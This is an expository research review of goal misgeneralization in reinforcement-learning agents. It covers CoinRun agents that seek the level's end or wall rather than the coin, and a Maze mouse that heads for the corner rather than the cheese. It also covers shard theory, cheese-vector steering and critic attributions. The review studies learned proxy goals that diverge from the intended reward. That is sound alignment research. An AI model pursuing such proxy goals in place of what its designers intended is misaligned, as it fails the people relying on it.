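Suppose the critic has three features: the coin, with a salience of 0.1; the wall, with 0.3; and their conjunction, with 0.1. Training on the pair now gives the coin a value of 0.2, the wall 0.6 and the conjunction 0.2. The agent's goal is partly additive and partly conjunctive. A coin alone is worth 0.2 and a wall alone 0.6, but the two side by side are worth 1 because the conjunction adds another 0.2.

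This suggests a way to measure conjunctive value in a real critic. The experimenter records the critic's value estimate for four otherwise identical scenes: with both objects, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with neither. Adding the estimates for "both" and "neither" and subtracting the other two cancels the separate values of the background, the coin and the wall, leaving the value of the conjunction. A result of zero means that the separate values add up. It does not show how the agent stores them, because a learner of Pearce's kind can also give zero after training on the pair alone.

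The effect of further training on the three values depends on which objects appear alone. The table gives the final values when the pair always earns a reward of 1.

| Levels added to those with the pair | Coin | Wall | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Coin alone, with reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall alone, without reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin alone with reward, and wall alone without | 1 | 0 | 0 |
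| Coin alone and wall alone, both without reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A designer would naturally try the fourth row. Rewarding the coin alone pushes its value to 1, and withholding reward from the wall alone pushes the wall's value to 0. The pair must still be worth 1, and the coin already supplies all of that, so the conjunction's value must be 0.

The conjunction takes the longest to reach its correct value. Suppose the coin, the wall and the conjunction start at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent repeatedly plays a round of three levels: the coin alone, the wall alone and the pair. After ten rounds the coin has risen to 0.74 and the wall has fallen to 0.02, but the conjunction has risen to 0.25. As the wall loses value, the predicted reward for the pair falls below its actual reward, and the updates raise the conjunction's value to make up part of the difference. The conjunction then slowly falls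 towards 0 as the coin nears 1, and after 100 rounds all three are within 0.02 of their correct values. If an experimenter stopped training after ten rounds because the agent barely valued walls, the agent would still value a coin beside a wall more than a coin alone.

Showing the agent only unrewarded walls is worse (third row). The wall loses its value, but the coin and the conjunction split the reward equally because they always appear together and have the same salience. A test that separates the coin from the wall would look like a success because the agent would go to the coin, but its critic would value a coin away from the wall only half as much as a coin beside it.

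Coins without walls, by contrast, would be enough alone in this example. The wall and the conjunction gain and lose value only in levels with the pair, always in a ratio of three to one, so their values can add up to zero only if both are zero. A real network won't be this tidy, since its features overlap and change as it learns.

Only the training in the table's last row produces a purely combined goal. In standard CoinRun, the agent never sees a coin or a wall that yields no reward, so the example gives no reason to expect a purely combined goal there unless the network barely represents the two objects separately.

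### A sign of the reward or a part of it

An agent may be drawn to the wall only because it signals that a coin is near, in which case the wall should stop attracting the agent once coins are worth nothing. If the wall has become part of what the agent pursues, it should keep attracting the agent whatever happens to the coin.

Animals often behave as if a sign of food were the food. Pigeons will peck at a lighted disk that signals grain, although the pecking earns them nothing. *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers* (1973) used high-speed photography to study their movements. Hungry birds pecked at the disk as they would peck at grain, and thirsty birds whose disk signaled water made drinking movements at it. When birds were both hungry and thirsty, most made eating movements at the stimulus that signaled food and drinking movements at the one that signaled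 water.

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes something similar in animals trained for shows. A raccoon that had to put two coins into a metal box to get food spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box without letting go. Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them, root at them and toss them in the air, until a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The behavior got worse over weeks, and making a pig hungrier did not stop it. The Brelands attributed this to instinct, since raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs. A network has no instinctive way of handling food, so the comparison applies only in that the animals kept treating an object like the reward even when this delayed the reward.

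*Outcome devaluation* tests why a cue attracts an animal, which cannot be determined from how the animal handles the cue. Experimenters make the reward worthless while the cue is absent, then bring back the cue.

*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) reports an experiment with 48 rats. A lever slid out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a drop of sugar water arrived in a receptacle elsewhere in the chamber. The rats did not have to do anything to get it. Some spent more of the eight seconds on the lever (*sign-tracking*), and others spent more of it at the receptacle (*goal-tracking*). The experimenters then gave half of the rats sugar water in their home cages, followed immediately by an injection that made them ill. The other half received both on different days. Finally, the experimenters presented the lever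 again without sugar water.

The rats that associated sugar with illness drank far less of it, and many drank none. During the lever test, they also visited the receptacle less but did not lose interest in the lever. A score comparing the two activities shifted towards the lever in both groups, but more in the rats that had learned to avoid sugar. Fewer visits to the receptacle also raise this score, so the safest conclusion is only that attraction to the lever survived. Nearly all the effects of devaluation came from the rats that preferred the receptacle.

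By this test, the lever was no longer just a sign of food. Sign-tracking rats will also work to make the lever appear even when no food comes with it, and *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Rats* cites several studies in which they kept responding to cues for devalued food. But these rats seem to be poor at using new information about an outcome, whatever the cue. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* tested rats with a light that signaled food, before they had seen any lever. Those that later turned out to be sign-trackers still went to the food cup when the light came on, even though they had learned that the food made them ill. Their responses to cues for devalued food could therefore reflect an old value they failed to update, rather than a value that belongs to the cue.

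An actor-critic agent like the one in CoinRun is likely to resemble these rats. Its critic produces one number for the whole scene and keeps no separate record of what the wall leads to. If the experimenter trained the agent further on levels with a coin but no wall and no reward, the coin's value in the first worked example would fall from 0.25 to 0. The wall would keep its value of 0.75 because it was absent from those levels, and the agent would still go to it afterwards. The wall would then count as a goal in the behavioral sense that Shah and colleagues use, but this would not show that the agent represents the wall as part of its reward.

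A fall in the wall's attraction would be the more surprising result, and would suggest that the wall had mattered only because of the coin. The experimenter would first have to rule out that the extra training had made the agent less active in general. As a control, the experimenter could train a second copy of the agent on the same number of extra levels, with an unrelated object in place of the coin.

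## The view that several goals form and compete

If a wall still attracted an agent after coins had lost their value, reaching the wall would count as a separate goal. According to *shard theory*, trained agents usually have several such goals, and the situation determines which one most influences the next action. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope first proposed the theory for human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes a value as an influence on decisions that particular situations activate. Rewarding events build up these influences, which Turner and Pope call *shards*. For example, when a friend's smile triggers a person's reward center, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend.

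Turner makes a similar case about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner thinks it is usually better to treat reward as something that changes the agent, or "chisels cognitive grooves" into it. A reward for picking up trash, for example, strengthens the routines that recognize trash, approach it and put it away. Many people instead treat reward as a measure of how good each outcome is, which a capable agent will try to maximize. PPO fits Turner's description fairly well, because it strengthens whatever computations produced an action that turned out better than the critic predicted, whether or not they form a single goal.

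Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains why an agent should form many goals. When a baby happens to get a lollipop, the baby's reward circuitry can't separate the recent computations that helped from those that didn't, so it strengthens all of them. Random jitters get credit too, but they don't reliably lead to more lollipops, so their credit doesn't build up. Udell concludes that simple agents come to value many of the proxies they can represent, rather than one proxy at random. Udell also thinks shard theory will probably not succeed.

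For CoinRun, this suggests that the coin, the wall and moving right could all gain some influence over the agent's behavior. However, Udell's argument applies only to proxies that bring additional reward, and once an agent reliably goes to coins, the wall beside them brings none. As in blocking, the wall would have to gain its influence before the agent learned to do this.

### The detour test

Team Shard, a group of researchers working on the theory, planned to find out whether an agent values only coins, a handful of proxies for coins or all the proxies. They proposed placing several proxies in an unfamiliar level, so that going to one takes the agent away from another, and varying the distances. An agent will never make a detour for a proxy it doesn't value, so if it goes out of its way for whichever one is close, it must value all of them to some extent.

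Suppose a coin lies up a side passage and a wall stands straight ahead. An agent that turns off for the coin when it is nearby but runs past when it is distant values both the coin and the wall. The detour also makes it unlikely that the agent picked up the coin by accident.

The absence of a detour is much weaker evidence. Discounting in CoinRun is so mild that the agent would never choose an object it valued much less than the other, however close that object was. The experimenter should therefore also test each proxy by itself.

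### Cheese in the corner

The most thorough detour tests so far use the Procgen game Maze, in which a mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so it had learned the location as a proxy for the cheese.

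The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly inside a square region in that corner, varying the region's side from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward in training.

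How much reward a corner-seeking mouse misses depends on the maze layout. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) points out that the corner square is always open, as is every second square from it in both directions, and that the squares diagonally next to these are always wall. A 2-by-2 region therefore has at most three open squares, the corner and its two neighbors, and the mouse crosses one neighbor to reach the corner. It can miss the cheese only if both neighbors are open and the cheese is on the other one. A 5-by-5 region has at least nine open squares, so the cheese is on the corner square in at most one level in nine, and the mouse often has to leave its route to get it.

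The agents' behavior fits this view. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 15 of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The two trained with regions of side 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 area, while those trained with larger regions sometimes did.

In standard CoinRun the coin is always at the wall, so the setup is most like the maze with a region of side 1. The agent trained on that maze showed no sign of a second goal. The evidence for several goals comes from agents whose training included distinguishing levels, where going to the corner was not enough. A weak attraction to cheese could have gone unnoticed in the first two agents, but their behavior fits the single-goal view better than shard theory.

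### When the mouse chooses the cheese

Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent with the 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. These mazes have no loops, so each has a single *decision square* where the two routes split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the mazes they kept, so it was not pursuing only the cheese or only the corner.

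They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three distances had stable effects: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse reached the cheese less often as any of these distances increased.

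| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner most affects whether the mouse finds the cheese. According to monte m, a member of the team, the mouse always found cheese placed inside the region it had trained on, and it succeeded less often as the cheese moved away from the corner, though the decline was not linear.

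The evidence that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice is partly experimental. When the team edited a maze to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the other two distances, the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent that only discounts later reward, because the mouse sees the whole maze at every step and only walking takes time. An effect of this distance would therefore be the most interesting of the three. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese close by activates the goal of getting it. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce the accuracy. Among the 13 agents with regions of side 3 to 15, the effect had the expected direction in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one. The other two distances had the expected effect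 in all 13.

In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. An earlier post by the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, says they first dismissed these cases as exceptions and later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "cheese" and "corner".

### Redirecting the mouse from inside the network

If the cheese and the corner attract the mouse through separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to change one attraction without changing the other. Mini and colleagues tried this by editing the network's internal signals as it ran. They worked at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the image. When the team moved the cheese, the high values in eleven of the channels moved with it.

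The researchers first replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

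When the team set just one of the layer's 32,768 values to 5.5, the mouse often walked towards the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated the average probability per step that the mouse would take the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

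These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. At a constant 0.7 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 3 percent of the time. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must respond to it too. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner.

The team also weakened the mouse's attraction to cheese. They recorded the layer's values at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and went towards the top right. This also worked in other mazes where the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that subtracting the vector hides cheese at that spot. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps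 because the mouse could already see the cheese clearly.

The researchers made a second vector from a maze edited to open a path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. In the example they show, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes. This is good evidence that the attractions to the corner and to the cheese are at least partly separate.

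A commenter on the original post asked why the team treated the best-studied channel as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. The team replied that different cheese channels seem to trigger slightly different cheese-seeking computations under different conditions. The experiments don't settle whether the channels are part of the motivation. They show that the network has some routine for going to wherever these channels mark cheese, but something other than the channels could set the strength of that routine.

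*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looked for where in the network the choice happens by comparing two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese began upwards in one and to the right in the other. Several channels near the end of the network signalled directions. In test mazes with the cheese in the training region, the cheese lay to the right in 98 percent of cases where the "right" channel gave a strong signal. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still followed the signal, which led to the corner in 65 percent of mazes and to the cheese in 33 percent.

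The "up" channel behaved in nearly the same way. The author switched it off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps, and the mouse's success rate rose from 40 to 52 percent.

These results complicate the view that two separate shards compete. The same channel directs the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so the two goals rely partly on the same part of the network. The author hypothesizes that many such components each promote an action, and that the last layers combine their effects and select the action with the strongest total support.

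### Whether training chose among goals that maximize reward

Turner uses the agent with the 5-by-5 region to criticize a common description of reinforcement learning, in which training selects policies that maximize reward and inductive biases only break ties between them. This description works when the cheese is always on the corner square, because going to the corner earns as much as going to the cheese. In the 5-by-5 region, going to the corner doesn't maximize reward, since the cheese is usually on another square. If reward took strict priority, Turner argues, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. Instead, it produced one with several goals, at least one of which would not maximize reward by itself.

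One reply was that hardly anyone holds the tie-breaking view. If reward came strictly first, training would nearly always favor a network that memorized its levels, and nobody seems to predict that. Langosco and colleagues don't hold the strict view either, since they expect a learned proxy only to correlate with the intended goal in training, so it could earn somewhat less reward than that goal would. People who made predictions before Team Shard published its results also expected the agent to have more than one goal.

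Turner's argument also leaves open that inductive biases determined which of two policies the agent learned, much as the tie-breaking view says. The mouse always found the cheese when the cheese was in the training region, so its policy as a whole may have come close to maximizing reward in training. "Go towards the top right, and go to the cheese once it is near" earns about as much there as "go to the cheese". Turner's argument does show that the agent didn't learn only to go to the corner, and the test mazes show that it didn't learn only to go to the cheese, so together they refute the strict single-goal view for this agent.

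The order of learning may explain how the agent came to have both goals. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* makes the "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and that training stopped once it always succeeded, before the first goal had disappeared. Team Shard's original post denies that the agent needed longer training. The two claims are compatible, because a mouse that always finds the cheese gets almost no further training signal, however long training continues.

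It is less clear how far the result extends to other agents. One critic thought slightly different training would produce a mouse that simply finds cheese. The critic offered even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, would reach the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes. A defender of the study expected that most slight changes in training would leave both goals in place.

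### How competing goals differ from additive value

Shard theory and the additive view overlap a good deal. Udell describes shards as terms in a utility function, and expects an agent whose shards negotiate perfectly to act roughly as if it were maximizing a blend of them. To find a difference, it helps to start with the simplest additive agent, for which the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value and distance matters only through discounting. At the decision square, this agent chooses the cheese if

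γ<sup>*c*</sup>*V*<sub>cheese</sub> > γ<sup>*k*</sup>*V*<sub>corner</sub>

where *c* and *k* are the numbers of steps to the cheese and to the corner.

The mouse doesn't behave like this agent. At γ = 0.999, twenty extra steps reduce a value by only 2 percent, so distance could often change the choice only if the cheese and the corner were worth almost the same. The distance to the corner should also matter as much as the distance to the cheese, but by itself it predicted the outcome no better than always guessing "cheese". (The original post did find that the mouse chose the cheese more often when the corner was farther away. This puzzled the team, although the additive agent would do the same. They later dismissed the effect as a statistical artifact.)

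The additive agent differs most clearly from the mouse in how it should respond to the position of the cheese. Because the two routes split at the decision square, the path from the cheese to the corner is *c* + *k* steps long. For a given *c*, a longer path puts the corner farther from the mouse, so the additive agent should choose the cheese more often. But the mouse chose the cheese less often when it was farther from the corner, at least when distance is measured in a straight line.

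An additive view can explain this if places have value too. If every square is worth more the closer it is to the top right, and cheese adds a fixed amount, then cheese near the corner has a higher total. This probably accounts for part of the effect, because even without cheese, the mouse was less likely to go to squares far from its usual route. Shard theory instead implies that the cheese *itself* attracts the mouse more strongly near the corner. In the terms used for the coin and the wall, this would be a conjunction between an object and a place.

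The regression can't distinguish these two explanations because every maze in it contains cheese, but a comparison of four scenes, like the one for the coin and the wall, could. The experimenter would choose two spots equally many steps from the decision square, one near the corner and one far from it. They would then record the mouse's probability of turning towards each spot with and without cheese there. The natural measure is the log-odds of turning towards the spot, because a network of this kind computes sums on that scale and then converts them to probabilities. If cheese raises the log-odds more for the spot near the corner, shard theory explains the behaviour better.

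An additive agent with fixed values also never turns back once it sets off for the cheese, because every step from the decision square towards the cheese brings the cheese one step closer and puts the corner one step farther away. An agent whose goals gain or lose strength as it moves might turn back. Team Shard suspected that the mouse was inconsistent in this way, but statistics about one decision per maze could not confirm it.

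A method from *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) might help explain why the mouse sometimes reached neither the cheese nor the corner. It maps every square to the square where the agent's most likely action leads. If two neighboring squares between the cheese and the corner led to each other, the mouse would tend to get stuck there.

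Such a trap would not prove that two goals were competing, because an agent with one goal can also get stuck. The agents in that study receive their target square as an input, so they have only one goal at a time. Nearly every square led to one target, but for another, most squares led to several "competing attractors" and almost none led to the target, probably because the agent had never properly learned to reach it. An experimenter could test the mouse by subtracting the cheese vector while it was stuck. If the mouse then continued to the corner, the cheese had been keeping it from getting there.

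## What the CoinRun agent pursues: coin, wall or rightward movement

In standard CoinRun training levels, the coin is always beside the wall, unlike the cheese in the mazes where the mouse learned to seek it away from the corner. To find out what CoinRun agents pursue, researchers have moved the coin, hidden it, let the agent walk through the wall and examined the signals inside the network.

### A coin detector in ordinary levels

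In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in a CoinRun agent without moving any objects in the game. They trained the agent with PPO on the original game for about two billion steps, until it failed about one level in 200. They then looked for the parts of the picture that raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. Since the coin is the only reward, this estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly reduced for the time it will take.

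Their method, *attribution*, divides the estimate among the signals at one hidden layer (the third of five convolutional layers in this case). Let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the strength of signal *i* on a given image, and let *F* be the rest of the network, which turns the layer's signals into the estimate. The method scales all the signals up from zero to their actual strength and records along the way how sensitive the estimate is to each one:

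attribution of signal *i* = *a*<sub>i</sub> × (average of ∂*F*/∂*a*<sub>i</sub> along the way)

The attributions add up to the estimate minus what *F* would output if every signal were zero. A positive attribution means that the signal raised the estimate.

Hilton's team grouped the layer's 32 channels into a smaller number of features and collected the image patches that activated each feature most strongly. One feature detected coins, and others detected buzzsaws, enemies and long left-facing walls. Coins usually raised the estimate. In one episode, it jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

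The attributions are compatible with several of the candidate goals, so they don't establish that the critic valued the coin. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Hilton's team point out that if the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

Attribution also can't distinguish a combined object from two separately valued ones. The earlier unit, which adds a coin signal of 1 and a wall signal of 1 and subtracts 1.5, outputs 0.5. As the two signals grow together from zero, the output stays at zero until they reach 0.75 and then rises, so the method attributes 0.25 to each. A unit that adds a quarter of each signal gets the same attributions. To tell the two units apart, the experimenter has to remove the coin, which lowers the first unit's output to 0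 and the second's to 0.25.

### Running past the coin

jbkjr and Langosco ran Hilton's published model on levels with the coin in a random place. Except when it bumped into the coin by accident, the model ignored it and went on to the end of the level, as their own agents did. The coin detector had therefore not made this agent a coin-seeker, even though coins raised its critic's estimate in ordinary levels.

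Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the main CoinRun paper, that the agent had learned an "action space proxy". They proposed that training favors going to the end of the level because moving as far right as possible is a simple policy in terms of actions. The coin would have been a simple goal only in terms of what the agent sees. Moving the coin could not show whether the agent had learned this proxy or a goal of reaching the wall.

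Much of the agent's success at getting the coin is accidental. Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50 percent.

With 50,000 levels, chance would shift the agent's score by less than half a percentage point, so the 3.63-point gap is probably real. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether the coin also attracted the agent. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, but one that has learned to clear obstacles may jump over some coins. A fair comparison needs an agent that has the same skills but can't see the coin.

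The 2022 version of the paper, by Langosco and colleagues, includes a baseline agent that could not see the coin. Their agent missed the moved coin less often than the baseline did, which is the main evidence that the coin influenced the actor at all. An agent that only moved right, only sought the wall, or only sought the coin and wall as one object should have missed the coin equally often whether or not it could see it.

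The coin may have influenced the agent only at short range. In ordinary levels, the agent has to land on the coin at the end, so it could have learned to steer towards a coin that was a step or two away. A detour test would measure how far out of its way the agent goes to reach the coin, but Langosco and colleagues only counted how often it missed the coin. The effect may also vary between agents, since hiding the coin made almost no difference to Shah and colleagues' agents.

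Armstrong and colleagues describe a case where accident played no part. The agent reached the end and kept jumping against the right wall, with the coin visible on the ground behind it. It would have had to turn back to get the coin, which it had rarely needed to do in training, so it may have lacked the skill.

Their other agent makes this less likely. It used ACE, a proprietary algorithm that compares rewarded images from training with unrewarded images from the altered levels and proposes two possible rewards. These corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of that reward. In the same situation, it went back for the coin.

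The extra training was 0.05 percent as long as the standard agent's training, which took 200 million steps. This fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that a little further training be enough for the intended goal. However, the ACE agent was not an exact copy of the standard one, because it also saw the previous two images.

The ACE agent, which was trained to seek the coin, got it in 71.70 percent of the levels, only 16 points more than a program that moved right at random. Within such a narrow range, a weak attraction to the coin might add only a point or two, which would be easy to mistake for a small improvement in dodging monsters.

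### What raises the critic's estimate

An agent that ignores the coin might still have a critic that assigns value to it. To check, jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's value estimate through one episode with the coin moved. They thought it plausible that the estimate reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall. A commenter, adamShimi, asked whether they had tried this with more than one episode.

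Langosco and colleagues later compared the critic's average estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

This is close to the four-scene comparison for measuring conjunctive value, with "at the end" in place of "with a wall". The critic's value estimate stayed high at the end without a coin, which is strong evidence that the main thing it valued was neither the coin alone nor the coin and wall together.

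The result is weaker evidence that the coin had no value to the agent. The wall may have overshadowed the coin, and variation between levels could hide a small effect of the coin. The yellow-brown shape that Hilton's network responded to as if it were a coin raised the network's estimate by only 3 points, even in a familiar setting.

The averages also do not show which part of the scene marked the end of the level for the agent. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, using a simpler method than Hilton's. They calculated how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin stood out only occasionally, as did enemies and buzzsaws.

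The signs in the maps were often hard to interpret, and a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate, so the researchers considered only the size of each pixel's influence. They concluded that the wall seemed to affect the estimate more than the coin did, but that the coin might still have some effect.

This need not conflict with the averages. Such a map shows how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in the coin's pixels, while the averages show how the estimate changes when the whole coin is missing. If brightening some of the coin's pixels would raise the estimate and brightening others would lower it, the coin could stand out on the map and still have almost no overall effect on the estimate.

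### Walking through the wall

Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was seeking the wall or moving right by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. If it had a 5 percent chance of stopping on each visit, the probability of it passing through all 114 times would be about 0.3 percent.

In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues show, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. An actor with the critic's goal would have stayed there or come back. They conclude that the actor's proxy goal was to move right and the critic's was to move to the wall, so the actor had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

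The critic's estimates and the actor's behavior can differ because the estimates shape the actor only through steps that the agent takes during training. In training the wall was solid, and the coin usually ended the level before the agent touched the wall, so the agent never stepped from the wall into the space beyond. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 8.5 one step past it. With no reward in between and a discount factor of 0.999, the advantage of that step is about 0.999 × 8.5 − 9, or −0.51. PPO would have made the step less likely only if the agent had taken it during training.

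An experimenter could test this explanation by freezing the critic and training the actor further on levels with permeable walls. If the explanation is right, the actor should learn to stop at the wall even though it gets no reward there. (If the critic also kept learning, its estimate for the wall would fall, because no coin would follow.)

Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference between the goals to the actor and the critic having different inductive biases. They can't confirm this directly from their agents, because the actor and critic share most of one network. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Procgen games with a separate network for each. They measured how much of different kinds of information each network's internal signals carried, compared with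 a shared network.

| Information about | Actor's own network | Critic's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The actor's network kept more information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's kept more about the level and how it unfolds over time. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed description that still lets the actor choose correctly has two states, "accept" and "reject", because any situations that call for the same action can share a state.

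Near the end of an ordinary CoinRun level, moving right is usually a good action whether or not the network detects the coin or the wall, so an actor can treat these situations alike without losing reward. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come, and a tall wall coming into view helps it do that. This would explain an actor that moves right and a critic that values the wall. It is only an analogy for the agents of Langosco and colleagues, because their actor and critic shared all but the last layers.

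The walk-through test's result of 114 out of 114 is weaker evidence against the wall as the actor's goal than it appears. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the end but never taught it what to do afterwards. An agent that sought the wall might reach it, keep moving rightward out of habit and end up past it, in a place unlike any in its training. Placing the wall to the left of the agent's starting point would be a cleaner test, if the agent can move left competently.

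The end of the level is usually out of view at the start, so an agent that sought a coin beside a wall would also learn to move right until it found one. With the coin elsewhere, it would run past the coin, reach the bare wall and perhaps keep going. The actor's behavior at the wall therefore can't rule out the coin and wall together as its goal, although the critic's estimates ruled it out for the critic. The agent missed the coin less often when the coin was in view, which is better evidence against that goal.

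### Coins out of place

Moving the coin may also change whether the network detects it. When jbkjr and Langosco applied Hilton's tools to levels with the coin moved, they no longer found a single clear coin feature. Several features had many coins among their strongest examples, but some of these features showed coins together with buzzsaws and others showed them with colored ground. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They called the results somewhat inconclusive, but thought the way the network detected coins depended on the surroundings.

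The agent might run past a coin because its network doesn't detect the coin in an unfamiliar place, rather than because it detects the coin and gives it no value. That would give some support to the idea that the network has features that respond to the coin and wall together, and stop responding once the coin is away from the wall.

Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent was clearly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several objections to this analysis of its features.

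The analysis mixed two versions of the game. Hilton's network trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's speed with two gray squares in the top left corner of the image. The levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares. Hilton's coin feature also responded strongly to one of the squares when the character was running right at full speed. The altered levels therefore moved the coin and removed something else that activated the coin feature.

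Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The procedure keeps the features that most affect the critic's output on the images it is given. If the coin feature had become less important, the procedure could have dropped it even though it still detected coins. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones. A lower attribution for the coin could then mean that the feature responded less to a misplaced coin, or that the later layers gave its signal less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

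The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead. Hilton's team labeled one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" because buzzsaws appeared in all of its strongest examples, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. Suppose a feature's activation rises by 1 for a buzzsaw and by 0.1 for a coin. The feature detects almost only buzzsaws, yet its strongest examples will all show a buzzsaw with a coin, just as they would for a feature that required both. The examples therefore can't establish that the network had features for combinations.

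An experiment with a different method also suggests that a CoinRun agent can lose track of the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent trained on ordinary levels request help on levels where the coin had been moved. For each request, an expert agent trained on such levels chose the next action. The researchers tried several rules for when to request help, including requesting it when the agent's most likely action had an unusually low probability.

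With these rules, the agent requested help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it reached the misplaced coin. Requesting help at random moments worked significantly better. One interpretation from Trinh and colleagues is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. If their agent, like that of Langosco and colleagues, has no memory and sees one image at a time, there is a simpler explanation. Such an agent couldn't notice that a level had gone on too long, but it would seldom have had to choose an action at the end wall during training, so it would not have learned a clear preference for any action there.

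Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the game image, called the expert in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the signals in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, and its decisions seemed to depend on ledges, where the coin often appeared in the altered levels.

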